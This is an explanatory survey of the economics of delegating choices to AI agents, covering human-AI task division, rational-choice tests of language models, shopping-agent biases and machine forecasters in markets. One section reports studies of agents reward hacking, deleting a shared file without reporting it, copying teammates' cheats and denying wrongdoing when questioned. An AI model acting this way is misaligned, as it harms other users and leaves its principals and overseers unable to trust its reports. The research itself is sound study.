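With an AI that succeeds 60% of the time, the owner does best to leave the decision with the employee. Giving that AI authority leaves her slightly worse off than having no AI. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time makes her worse off whoever decides, because the employee's lost effort outweighs the AI's contribution. An owner may therefore choose a less reliable AI than she could have had. She may even want what Athey and colleagues call an "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations the employee particularly dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid falling back on them.

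The argument fails for very good machines. Once $E$ reaches $\alpha$, which is 90% here, the AI should have authority no matter how hard the employee would otherwise have worked, because even a perfectly informed employee would pick a project worth only 90 dollars to her. The model also leaves out pay, and a firm that can reward the employee for good findings has less need to hold back its software.

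Some evidence suggests that people do make less effort when an AI helps them. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

### Who should decide last

A firm can also have one decision maker review the other's work. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, is the source of the rule that the last reviewer should be the one with the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced. In the simplest case, the rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share $p$ of draft decisions is wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $n$ of the good ones. The share of wrong decisions after the review is:

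$$p' = p(1 - c) + (1 - p)\,n$$

Applying this to reviewers A and B in each order shows that B should go last whenever $c_B/n_B$ is greater than $c_A/n_A$. The original share of errors, $p$, does not affect which order is better. The order matters because a later reviewer can catch an error an earlier one introduced, while nobody catches the errors the last one introduces.

The best final reviewer may therefore be one who improves the drafts only a little. Suppose half of the draft decisions are wrong. An AI corrects 90% of the wrong ones and spoils 6% of the good ones, a ratio of 15. A cautious manager corrects only 30% but spoils 1%, a ratio of 30. If the AI goes first, it cuts the error rate from 50% to 8%, and the manager then cuts it to about 6.5%. In the opposite order, 7.4% of decisions end up wrong, so the manager should have the final say even though the AI does nearly all of the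 correcting.

Zhong thinks generative AI is more likely than earlier technology to belong in the last position, but names hallucination, the confident invention of facts, as the main risk. Hallucinations add new errors, which is a serious flaw in a last reviewer.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) offers a simpler check for yes-or-no decisions. Overruling the AI helps only if the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases where it was overruled. If a manager overrules it 100 times and it was wrong in 40 of those cases, the manager has corrected 40 decisions and spoiled 60. A firm can check this in its own records if it eventually learns which decisions were right.

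### An experiment in dividing the work

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared several ways of dividing work between people and AI. They asked members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and paid them more for accurate answers. Participants could search the web. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. It estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

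In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. The researchers used the results to work out which statements the AI should handle alone. They then tested five arrangements, including the four below, on new participants. The figure for the AI alone comes from its answers to all the statements.

| Who judged the statements | Share correct |
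|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where it was confident, people alone on the rest | 74.7% |
| AI where it was confident, people who saw its probability on the rest | 74.9% |

The AI alone did slightly better than people who saw its probabilities, but splitting the statements between the AI and people did better than either. In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. When the AI's probability was 50%, it was no better than a coin toss, while people were right about 62% of the time. Showing people the AI's probabilities for these uncertain statements added only 0.2 percentage points to their accuracy, too little to distinguish from chance.

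People did worse when they handled the statements on which the AI was confident, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI's view would have added only 0.1. As Athey and colleagues predicted, people also made less effort when the AI was certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement than when it was evenly divided, but this did little harm to their accuracy.

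Professionals may make a different mistake and give AI predictions too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that this was partly why AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average.

GPT-4o is now an old model. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used their measurements of how people respond to AI to project the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. They estimate that the model alone would judge 86.4% of statements correctly. The best division of work, in which people would judge about 14% of the statements, would raise accuracy to 86.7%. If people saw the model's probabilities but judged every statement themselves, accuracy would be only 83.0%. On this task, a person who wants accurate answers would therefore lose 0.3 percentage points of accuracy by handing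 over the whole job, compared with 3.7 points by keeping the final decision on every statement.

The experiment bears on only part of the inequality. Each statement had a correct answer, which everyone wanted, so there was no preference gap. A tenant therefore can't use the experiment to decide whether to let an AI choose her flat.

### Why instructions are always incomplete

A preference gap can arise because a principal can't write down what she wants in every possible case, even for a simple purchase. If bicycles differ in ten features and each feature has three levels, there are 59,049 kinds of bicycle, before counting differences in price or condition. A principal who asks for "a good used bicycle" leaves nearly all of the ranking to the agent.

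Hadfield and Koh regard a gap between human preferences and AI choices as inevitable. Their comparison with incomplete contracts draws on a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield. Developers can still choose how an agent handles the gap, and in particular when it should stop and ask.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two ways an instruction can fail. The principal may be unable to state her preferences fully or consistently, or the agent may misread what she did state. A more capable model can reduce misreading and ask better questions, but answering each question takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save. A principal who has to answer questions about all ten features of a bicycle still does much of the work of choosing one.

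The problem grows with the number of things a person cares about. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by Annie Liang (2025) in which people search for a partner through AI "clones", imperfect copies of themselves that can interact with an unlimited number of other clones. In the model, when people differ in many dimensions, even small errors in the copies lead to such poor matches that a person does better by meeting just two people herself and choosing between them.

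Small errors matter because they accumulate. If a copy has a 99% chance of getting each trait right, it has about a 90% chance of getting all of 10 traits right, but only about a 13% chance of getting all of 200 right. A larger pool of candidates does not correct these errors.

Liang compares meeting people with leaving the match entirely to the clones. A person could instead let the clones draw up a shortlist and then meet everyone on it. She would get some of the benefit of the larger pool and a chance to notice what her clone got wrong. For choices with one or two dimensions, such as selling a house, an imperfect clone does much less harm.

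### How often agents depart from their instructions

The agents discussed so far try to do what their principals ask, but AI agents sometimes do something that only looks like success. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) puts the figure for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. In one run it describes, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

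Differences this large can decide whether delegation is worthwhile. Suppose the hotel agent, which saved its principal 48 dollars, would cost her 500 dollars whenever it cheated. If it cheated 0.8% of the time, her expected loss would be 4 dollars and she should still use it. At 62.8%, it would be 314 dollars, more than the agent saved her. An actual booking would probably offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so these rates are better for comparing models than for predicting losses.

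Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With no rule against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. However, four models cheated more under the stronger instructions.

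A principal also cannot rely on asking the agent what it did. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models cheated in security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the detection software may miss cases.

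Ordinary users complain more often about agents that do too much than about reward hacking. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. Its software classed 43% of them as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking, and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about tasks that went well, so the reports cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

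### Incentives for an agent that doesn't want money

When a human delegate might shirk or mislead, economists usually recommend changing his incentives. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that principal-agent theory, which covers such cases, also fits AI agents. An AI agent has information its supervisor lacks, including reasoning the supervisor may never see, and in some tests models have pursued goals that nobody gave them. The paper's example of the theory is a gold miner who works hard only if the mine's owner offers him a bonus for a rich find.

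The bonus works because the miner wants the money. An AI agent can spend money for its principal, but it has no rent to pay and nothing to save for. This makes it easier to employ in some ways. Athey and colleagues point out that effort is no real burden to an AI, so nobody needs to compensate it for working hard. Developers can also make it indifferent to risk, whereas a cautious person wants extra pay for accepting an uncertain income.

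But the principal also loses her usual way of making a delegate care about results. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) note that a human consultant may want a project to succeed because it will look good on a résumé. In their model, an AI adviser sees only its conversation with the user, so its aims cannot depend on what happens afterwards. An adviser trained to seem helpful may stress a product's most striking features, even if they are unrepresentative. The paper gives an example in which the adviser says only true things and a fully rational user still gains nothing from the advice.

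An agent that places orders can see more of the results than such an adviser can. But a bonus after a good purchase would not affect its next one unless someone used the result to retrain the model or included it in the next instructions. Training is the closest thing an AI has to a wage, because it strengthens behaviour that scores well. The developer sets those scores, though, and the same model then serves many principals.

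Threats may work on some models. The strictest instructions in Kouremetis's experiment threatened failure and cut cheating sharply, but they also spelled out what counted as cheating, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Letting agents see a teammate's cheating rejected seems to deter them poorly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Many of these agents apparently learned how to cheat from the rejected submission, where a human worker who saw a colleague caught would learn that cheating is risky.

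The parts of the theory that don't depend on what the delegate wants apply best to AI agents. Rauba and colleagues recommend monitoring agents more closely and screening them to learn what they are like before relying on them. A principal can choose a model that rarely cheats in tests, limit what it can spend and require her approval for anything she can't undo. She can also give incentives to the company that supplies the agent, which does want money, by paying only for good results or insisting on refunds for bad purchases. That gives the company a reason to prevent failures that a customer can prove, but much less reason to close a preference gap, because a tenant can't easily prove that another flat would have suited her better.

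## How well machine choices fit the theory of rational choice

A tenant who calls her AI agent irrational for picking the wrong flat could mean any of three faults. The agent may have been inconsistent, accepting a flat on Monday and rejecting an identical one on Tuesday. It may have calculated badly, perhaps by leaving heating out of the monthly cost. Or it may have been consistent and calculated correctly, but ranked the flats by something she doesn't care about. Economic theory deals more with consistency and calculation than with whether choices serve a principal's wants, because in most of its models people choose for themselves. A language model can do well on one of these three things and badly on another.

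### Testing consistency from choices alone

Economists can test a shopper's consistency without asking what she wants. Under the approach known as revealed preference, if she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was also cheaper, she must like the first strictly more, since she could have bought the other one and had money left for something extra. Suppose she spends 12 dollars a week on apples and pears:

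| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | She buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 dollar | 2 dollars | 2 apples, 5 pears | 9 dollars |
| Week 2 | 2 dollars | 1 dollar | 5 apples, 2 pears | 9 dollars |

Her purchase in week 1 shows that she prefers two apples and five pears to five apples and two pears, and her purchase in week 2 shows the opposite. No stable ranking in which more fruit is better can explain both.

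The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of three or more purchases. Write $x_t$ for the basket she buys at prices $p_t$. If her purchases reveal, directly or through a chain, that $x_t$ is at least as good as $x_s$, GARP requires that:

$$p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s$$

In words, $x_t$ must not have been the cheaper basket on the day she bought $x_s$. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when it could have come from maximising some utility function that increases with the quantity of every good. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that the theorem holds in both directions. If a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of those purchases could show her to be irrational in this sense.

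Afriat also devised the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly choices violate GARP. To compute it, one counts a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent, and finds the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. In the example, the shopper spent 12 dollars each week and the other week's basket would have cost 9, so the index is 0.75. This means, roughly, that she wastes up to a quarter of her budget.

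### How consistent language models are

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The model completed four sets of 25 tasks, and in each task it divided 100 points between two goods at different prices. Depending on the set, the goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set 100 times and ran a parallel experiment with 347 Americans. The table shows the average efficiency index.

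| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5 with prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5 choosing from 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

These tasks can detect inconsistent choices, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who picked at random violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than people until the researchers reworded prices from "one point buys so many units" to "one unit costs so many points", which left every budget the same. People also became less consistent after the rewording, but by a smaller amount.

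The rewording also affected demand. Under the original wording, GPT-3.5 bought less of a good as its relative price rose. Under the new wording, it barely responded to prices in the tasks on risk and time, and in the sharing task it tended to buy more of whichever good had become more expensive. The law of demand, which holds under many kinds of irrational behavior, can therefore fail when the buyer is a machine. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model defaulted to even splits, which are common in its training text.

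Two goods make for a narrow test. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to compare 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers put each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ to allow for answers that vary. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then:

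$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If $x$ has an average utility of 1, $y$ has 0 and both have a spread of 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose $x$ about 76% of the time. The formula predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, like the tea drinker's preferences. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

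Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow, but their evidence shows that these values need not be consistent over time. GPT-4o discounted future money along a hyperbolic curve, as people often do. An agent that discounts this way may plan to wait 13 months for $1,100 rather than take $1,000 after 12, then take the $1,000 once the 12 months have passed.

The forced choice between "A" and "B" is a weakness of the method, because a respondent who is indifferent must still pick one, and the researcher will record a preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings do not replicate when a model may say that it is indifferent. They also gave five leading models opinion-survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words.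 On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same survey.

An agent that prefers a holiday to a bicycle should also prefer a better holiday to the same bicycle. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested models on this principle, which avoids relying on a single set of comparisons. It took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, used a model to write three better and three worse versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A tested model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved.

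Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best at 80.1%. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. Most of the curves still rose overall. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they could recognise an improvement but did not reliably carry it over to other comparisons. The models seem to tend to favour better options without ranking them precisely.

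Size did not help in any regular way, as the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show:

| | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The subject mattered at least as much. Among models that reasoned first, the average was 89% for outcomes about life and species and 39% for outcomes about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, a delegate's choices may be hardest to predict on the most disputed questions.

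*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to expose human biases. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers, although Marwala and Hurwitz had expected machines to be more rational than people.

### Getting the sums right

A delegate with a stable ranking will still choose badly if it can't work out which option ranks highest. In 2024, Narun Raman and colleagues built STEER, a set of tests that measures such skills in decision theory and games. The best model at the time, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing, according to Hadfield and Koh. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) describes a second set of tests on ordinary market decisions, such as how many workers to hire at a given wage.

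Suppose a workshop with $L$ workers makes $10\sqrt{L}$ lamps a day, sells each lamp for 80 dollars and pays each worker 100 dollars a day. Its daily profit is $800\sqrt{L} - 100L$, which peaks at 1,600 dollars with 16 workers. A student would find this with calculus, but if a multiple-choice question offers 9, 16, 25 and 36 workers, one can compute the profit for each and pick the highest. Raman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used this shortcut in every correct answer they checked. On profit-maximisation questions, GPT-4o got 33.2% right when it could see the options while reasoning and 27.1% when it couldn't, barely better than guessing. None of the models tested got more than 10% right when they had to produce the answer without any options.

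Some models also solved an easier problem than the one they were given. In 36.2% of its wrong answers about spreading spending over time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated two years of future income as if it all arrived after one year. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, was the most accurate of the 27 models on all 13 topics it attempted, including the profit questions that the others had failed.

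These scores come from models that are now old. A model that can prove new theorems is unlikely to fail at first-year profit maximisation. The tendency to answer a slightly different question from the one asked may be harder to remove, and a principal may not notice it because the arithmetic she can check will be correct.

### Whether the choices serve the principal

A delegate with the same 12 dollars a week for fruit might spend all of it on apples, buying 12 in the first week and 6 in the second. Twelve apples would have cost 24 dollars in the second week, so the purchases don't contradict each other, and the efficiency index is 1. The delegate also makes no arithmetic mistakes. But if its principal is allergic to apples, the preference gap is the whole value of her fruit budget. A delegate that picked fruit at random would probably fail the consistency test, but it would buy her some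 pears, which she could eat.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's answers. These implied that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few principals would share this ranking, though if Khan and colleagues are right, the forced choices may have created some of it.

It is easier to train a model to choose consistently than to choose what people want. Andrews proposes generating large numbers of artificial choices and penalising a model during training for contradicting itself. The method is easy to apply because nobody has to say which answers are good. For the same reason, it can't bring the model's ranking of options closer to what anyone wants, and Andrews warns that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible goals. *EconEvals Benchmarks and Litmus Tests for Economic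 Decision Making by LLM Agents* scores a model's coherence separately from its competence at a single clear objective and from how it trades off conflicting objectives.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used a mock online shop to test what shopping agents respond to. The shop displayed eight products in two rows of four. They told three models to choose something that would suit a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The table applies their estimates to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

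| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Moves from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents preferred lower prices and higher ratings, and they were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers choosing between brands. But for two of the three agents, moving a product up a row raised its sales far more than cutting its price by a tenth. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias remained, in a different form, when they received the products as a plain list of data instead of a web page.

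The agents' choices may still fit a stable ranking if position is treated as a product feature that they like. But the principal gains nothing from a stapler's having been in the top row, so the bias becomes part of the preference gap. The ranking may also change when the model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

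Other mistakes would hurt almost any principal. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 chose a more expensive one about 9% of the time. When the only difference was that one product's rating was 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose another in 28.7% of trials. Such errors became rarer as the differences grew, and newer models generally made fewer of them. With a price difference of 1%, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose the cheapest product more than 63% of the time.

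Allouah and colleagues also had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. In three quarters of the cases this had no clear effect. In the rest, some gains were large, such as 23.6 percentage points of market share for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer. The price and the product had not changed, so the new wording alone must have caused the extra purchases.

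The experiments show that a shopper can't assume her agent ranks products as she would just because it gives sensible reasons. They don't show that she would do better by choosing for herself, since people also favour products at the top of a page and trust a shop's recommendations. Stating what she wants helps in part. Agents told to put price first became much more sensitive to price and less swayed by the "Overall Pick" label, though some bias towards position remained.

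### Limited computation and the choice of goal

Some inconsistency comes from how little a model computes before it answers. In the tests by Ajayi and colleagues, the smallest GPT-5.4 model was more consistent with reasoning than the largest was without it. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that models often violated the axioms behind expected utility, but less often when they reasoned for longer. A principal can therefore sometimes get more consistent choices by paying for more computation, though the pass rate of one Chinese model, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

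Finding the best option sometimes takes more computation than is practical. Suppose a shop sells 60 items, and each one's usefulness depends on what else is in the basket. There are more than a billion billion possible baskets, and a machine that checked a billion every second would need about 36 years to check them all. A cleverer search can skip most of them if the values follow a pattern. But if any combination might be unusually good, only a full check can guarantee finding the best one. Machines, like Simon's house seller, will often have to stop at an option that is good enough.

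Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given, but the designer of a machine can choose them. Parkes and Wellman pointed out that when the machine's abilities are limited, a designer may get better results by giving it a goal that differs from her own.

Imagine an online shop whose owner lets an AI decide which unhappy customers get refunds. Customers who are refused a refund leave at once, while those who get one stay for a year and bring in 10 dollars of profit a month, or 120 dollars in all. The owner wants to grant every refund that costs less than 120 dollars. But the AI can plan only one month ahead, so if she tells it to maximise profit, it will count a customer as worth 10 dollars and refuse any larger refund. She can correct this by adding a bonus of 110 dollars, which no one is actually paid, to the AI's score for every customer who stays. The AI then values a customer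 at 120 dollars and makes the same decisions she would have made.

The bonus works only while the AI is short-sighted. If the supplier upgrades it to plan a full year ahead, it will count all 120 dollars of profit plus the bonus, and pay up to 230 dollars to keep a customer worth 120. The upgraded AI will then serve the owner worse than the old one did until she removes the bonus.

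## Rational expectations in markets with machine forecasters

A machine that buys shares or decides what to plant has to forecast prices. Unlike the weather, a price can depend on what people forecast. Sargent's *Rational Expectations* gives the example of a crop whose price depends on how many acres farmers plant, which depends on the price they expect at harvest. A forecaster in such a market can be consistent and good at arithmetic and still be wrong because it has misjudged the other forecasters.

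### A claim about a whole market

The economist John Muth proposed the hypothesis of rational expectations in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961). Write $p^e_{t+1}$ for a forecast of the next price and $I_t$ for everything the forecaster knows when she makes it. The hypothesis, that forecasts equal what the true model predicts, is then:

$$p^e_{t+1} = E[\,p_{t+1} \mid I_t\,]$$

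The difficulty is that the price on the right depends on everyone's forecasts. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, used a simple rule for a crop market with six forecasters. Leaving out small random shocks, it is:

$$p = \tfrac{20}{21}\,(123 - \bar p^e)$$

Here $\bar p^e$ is the average forecast. If all six expect a price of 50, farmers plant little and the price is about 69.5. If all six expect 70, there is a glut and the price is about 50.5. A shared forecast is correct only if it is 60.

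If five of them expect 50, the sixth would be wrong to forecast 60, because the others' low forecasts will make the crop scarce. Her best forecast is about 66.9. So a rational forecast has to be right given everyone else's, and Muth's hypothesis is that all the forecasts are right in this sense at once. QuantEcon, a collection of online economics lectures, expresses a firm's best output as a function of the industry's average output, $x = h(X)$. In equilibrium, the firm's best output equals the average, so $X = h(X)$.

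*Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* objects that Muth offered no method for finding such a forecast except to compute it from complete knowledge of the market. Muth assumed that competition would favour good forecasters, which is true only if better forecasts are worth more than they cost. Machines make that condition easier to meet by making forecasts cheaper, but forecasters still need to know what others will forecast.

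Some markets also correct forecasting mistakes much better than others. In a share market, high forecasts raise the price, since people buy what they expect to go up. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues modelled this with the rule $p = \tfrac{20}{21}(\bar p^e + 3)$. The correct shared forecast is again 60, but if everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 69.5, so everyone is nearly right and has little reason to change their forecast. When they put copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in both markets, prices swung quickly towards 60 in the crop market and moved there slowly in the share market. Neither model strictly followed rational expectations.

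### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas showed why rational expectations matter for policy. Suppose unemployment falls by half a percentage point for every point that inflation exceeds expectations, and people have long expected 2%. A government looking at past data might conclude that 4% inflation would permanently lower unemployment by a full point. But once people expect 4%, the gain disappears. The pattern in the data was real, but it depended on people's inflation forecasts, which the policy changed.

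Lucas concluded that a pattern estimated under one policy is a poor guide to what would happen under another. Economists should start from things that policy doesn't affect, such as what people want and what technology can do, and work out how forecasts would change under the new policy.

People may take years to revise how they forecast, but a firm can retrain its forecasting model overnight, so the government in the example might lose its gain by the next morning. Behaviour can also change when policy hasn't. For example, the Google update reversed a shopping agent's preference between rows, although the shop's rules and what shoppers wanted stayed the same. Lucas's remedy is less useful here because a supplier can change a machine's goals as well as its forecasts.

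Frequent retraining does not by itself produce rational expectations. A model trained only on past prices will make systematic errors after every policy change until enough new prices arrive. A model that also takes the central bank's announcements as input can adjust at once, provided it correctly predicts whether the bank will do what it announced. The central bank can also test a draft announcement on a copy of the model to see how the forecasts change, which it can't do with a whole population.

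### Would better forecasters make markets more efficient?

Marwala and Hurwitz made four claims about markets with many machine forecasters. Machine forecasts would be more consistent than human ones, since people change their minds for irrelevant reasons. Gaps in information between traders would shrink, because AI makes it easier to find out what the other side knows. Trading volume would fall as a result. Markets would become more efficient, meaning prices would better reflect the available information.

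It is plausible that machine forecasters are more consistent than people, but this proves little about rational expectations. A machine that always forecasts 70 when the price is always 60 is perfectly consistent and always 10 too high. If people's forecasts range from 40 to 80 but center on 60, their average is more accurate than the machine's forecast.

AI should make prices more accurate by lowering the cost of research, as Marwala and Hurwitz expected, but prices cannot always be exactly right as long as research costs something. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz published this paradox in 1980. Suppose that a fund can trade 10,000 shares of a company before it moves the price, and that researching the company costs 5,000 dollars. The research pays only if the price is wrong by more than 50 cents a share on average. If AI cuts the cost to 500 dollars, the research pays once the price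 is wrong by more than 5 cents, so traders have a reason to correct smaller errors. But if prices were always exactly right, nobody would spend even 500 dollars on research, and nothing would keep prices right. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough for traders to recover what they spend on research.

Rational expectations models also have trouble explaining trading volume. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem, which assumes that traders began with the same beliefs, already held what suited them, and all know that everyone is rational. Under these assumptions, new private information gives them no reason to trade, however much of it each has. Suppose Ann holds a share that she and Ben both valued at 60 dollars yesterday, and today Ben offers her 62. He has no special need for it, so he has presumably learned something good about the company, and she should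 refuse. If she accepts, she has presumably learned something bad, and he should withdraw.

Marwala and Hurwitz thought volume would fall because information gaps would shrink, but among fully rational traders those gaps would not cause any trade. People would still sell shares to pay for a house or buy them to save for retirement, but purely speculative trading would stop. Their last two claims are also hard to combine. Someone who pays for research needs to trade with people who know less, and if machines that refuse suspicious offers replace those people, the research no longer pays. Grossman and Stiglitz expected little trade in markets where information is very cheap, because traders would believe nearly the same things.

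So far, machine traders don't behave as the no-trade theorem predicts. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) ran markets in which all the AI traders started with the same cash, shares and information. They still traded, and they traded more when their forecasts differed more.

### Fifteen models in one market

The most direct test of Muth's hypothesis on machines comes from Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*. They repeated a 2008 experiment by Cars Hommes and others, with language models in place of people. Six forecasters each advise a pension fund, which can keep money in the bank at 5% interest per period or buy a share that pays an average dividend of 3. In each of 50 periods they forecast the next price, and the market sets the current one:

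$$p_t = \frac{1}{1.05}\left(\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h=1}^{6} p^e_{h,t+1} + 3\right)$$

The sum is over the six forecasts for the next period. The share is worth 3/0.05 = 60, because 60 in the bank would earn the same 3 per period. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60. The forecasters know the dividend and the interest rate, but they don't see the equation or one another's forecasts. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and one that misses by 7 or more earns nothing. Forecasts are capped at 1,000, but forecasters learn this only if they try to exceed it.

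Some bubbles here are consistent with rational expectations. If the price is 160 and everyone expects 165, the equation gives (165 + 3)/1.05 = 160, so the forecasts agree with the price. The gap above 60 can keep growing by 5% per period as long as everyone expects it to and the forecasters have not discovered the cap. A gap that grows faster indicates speculation.

Saxena and colleagues first ran markets with six copies of one model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The last column of the table gives the share of forecasters whose errors followed a pattern they could have corrected.

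| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 430 | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 425 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 | 919 | 75% |
| People (2008) | 83% | 204 | 790 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 76 | 95 | 100% |
| OLMO-Instruct | 0% | 68 | 77 | 95% |
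| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65 | 78 | 98% |
| R1-Qwen | 0% | 65 | 73 | 79% |
| R1-Llama | 0% | 61 | 67 | 87% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | 61 | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 60 | 66 | 81% |
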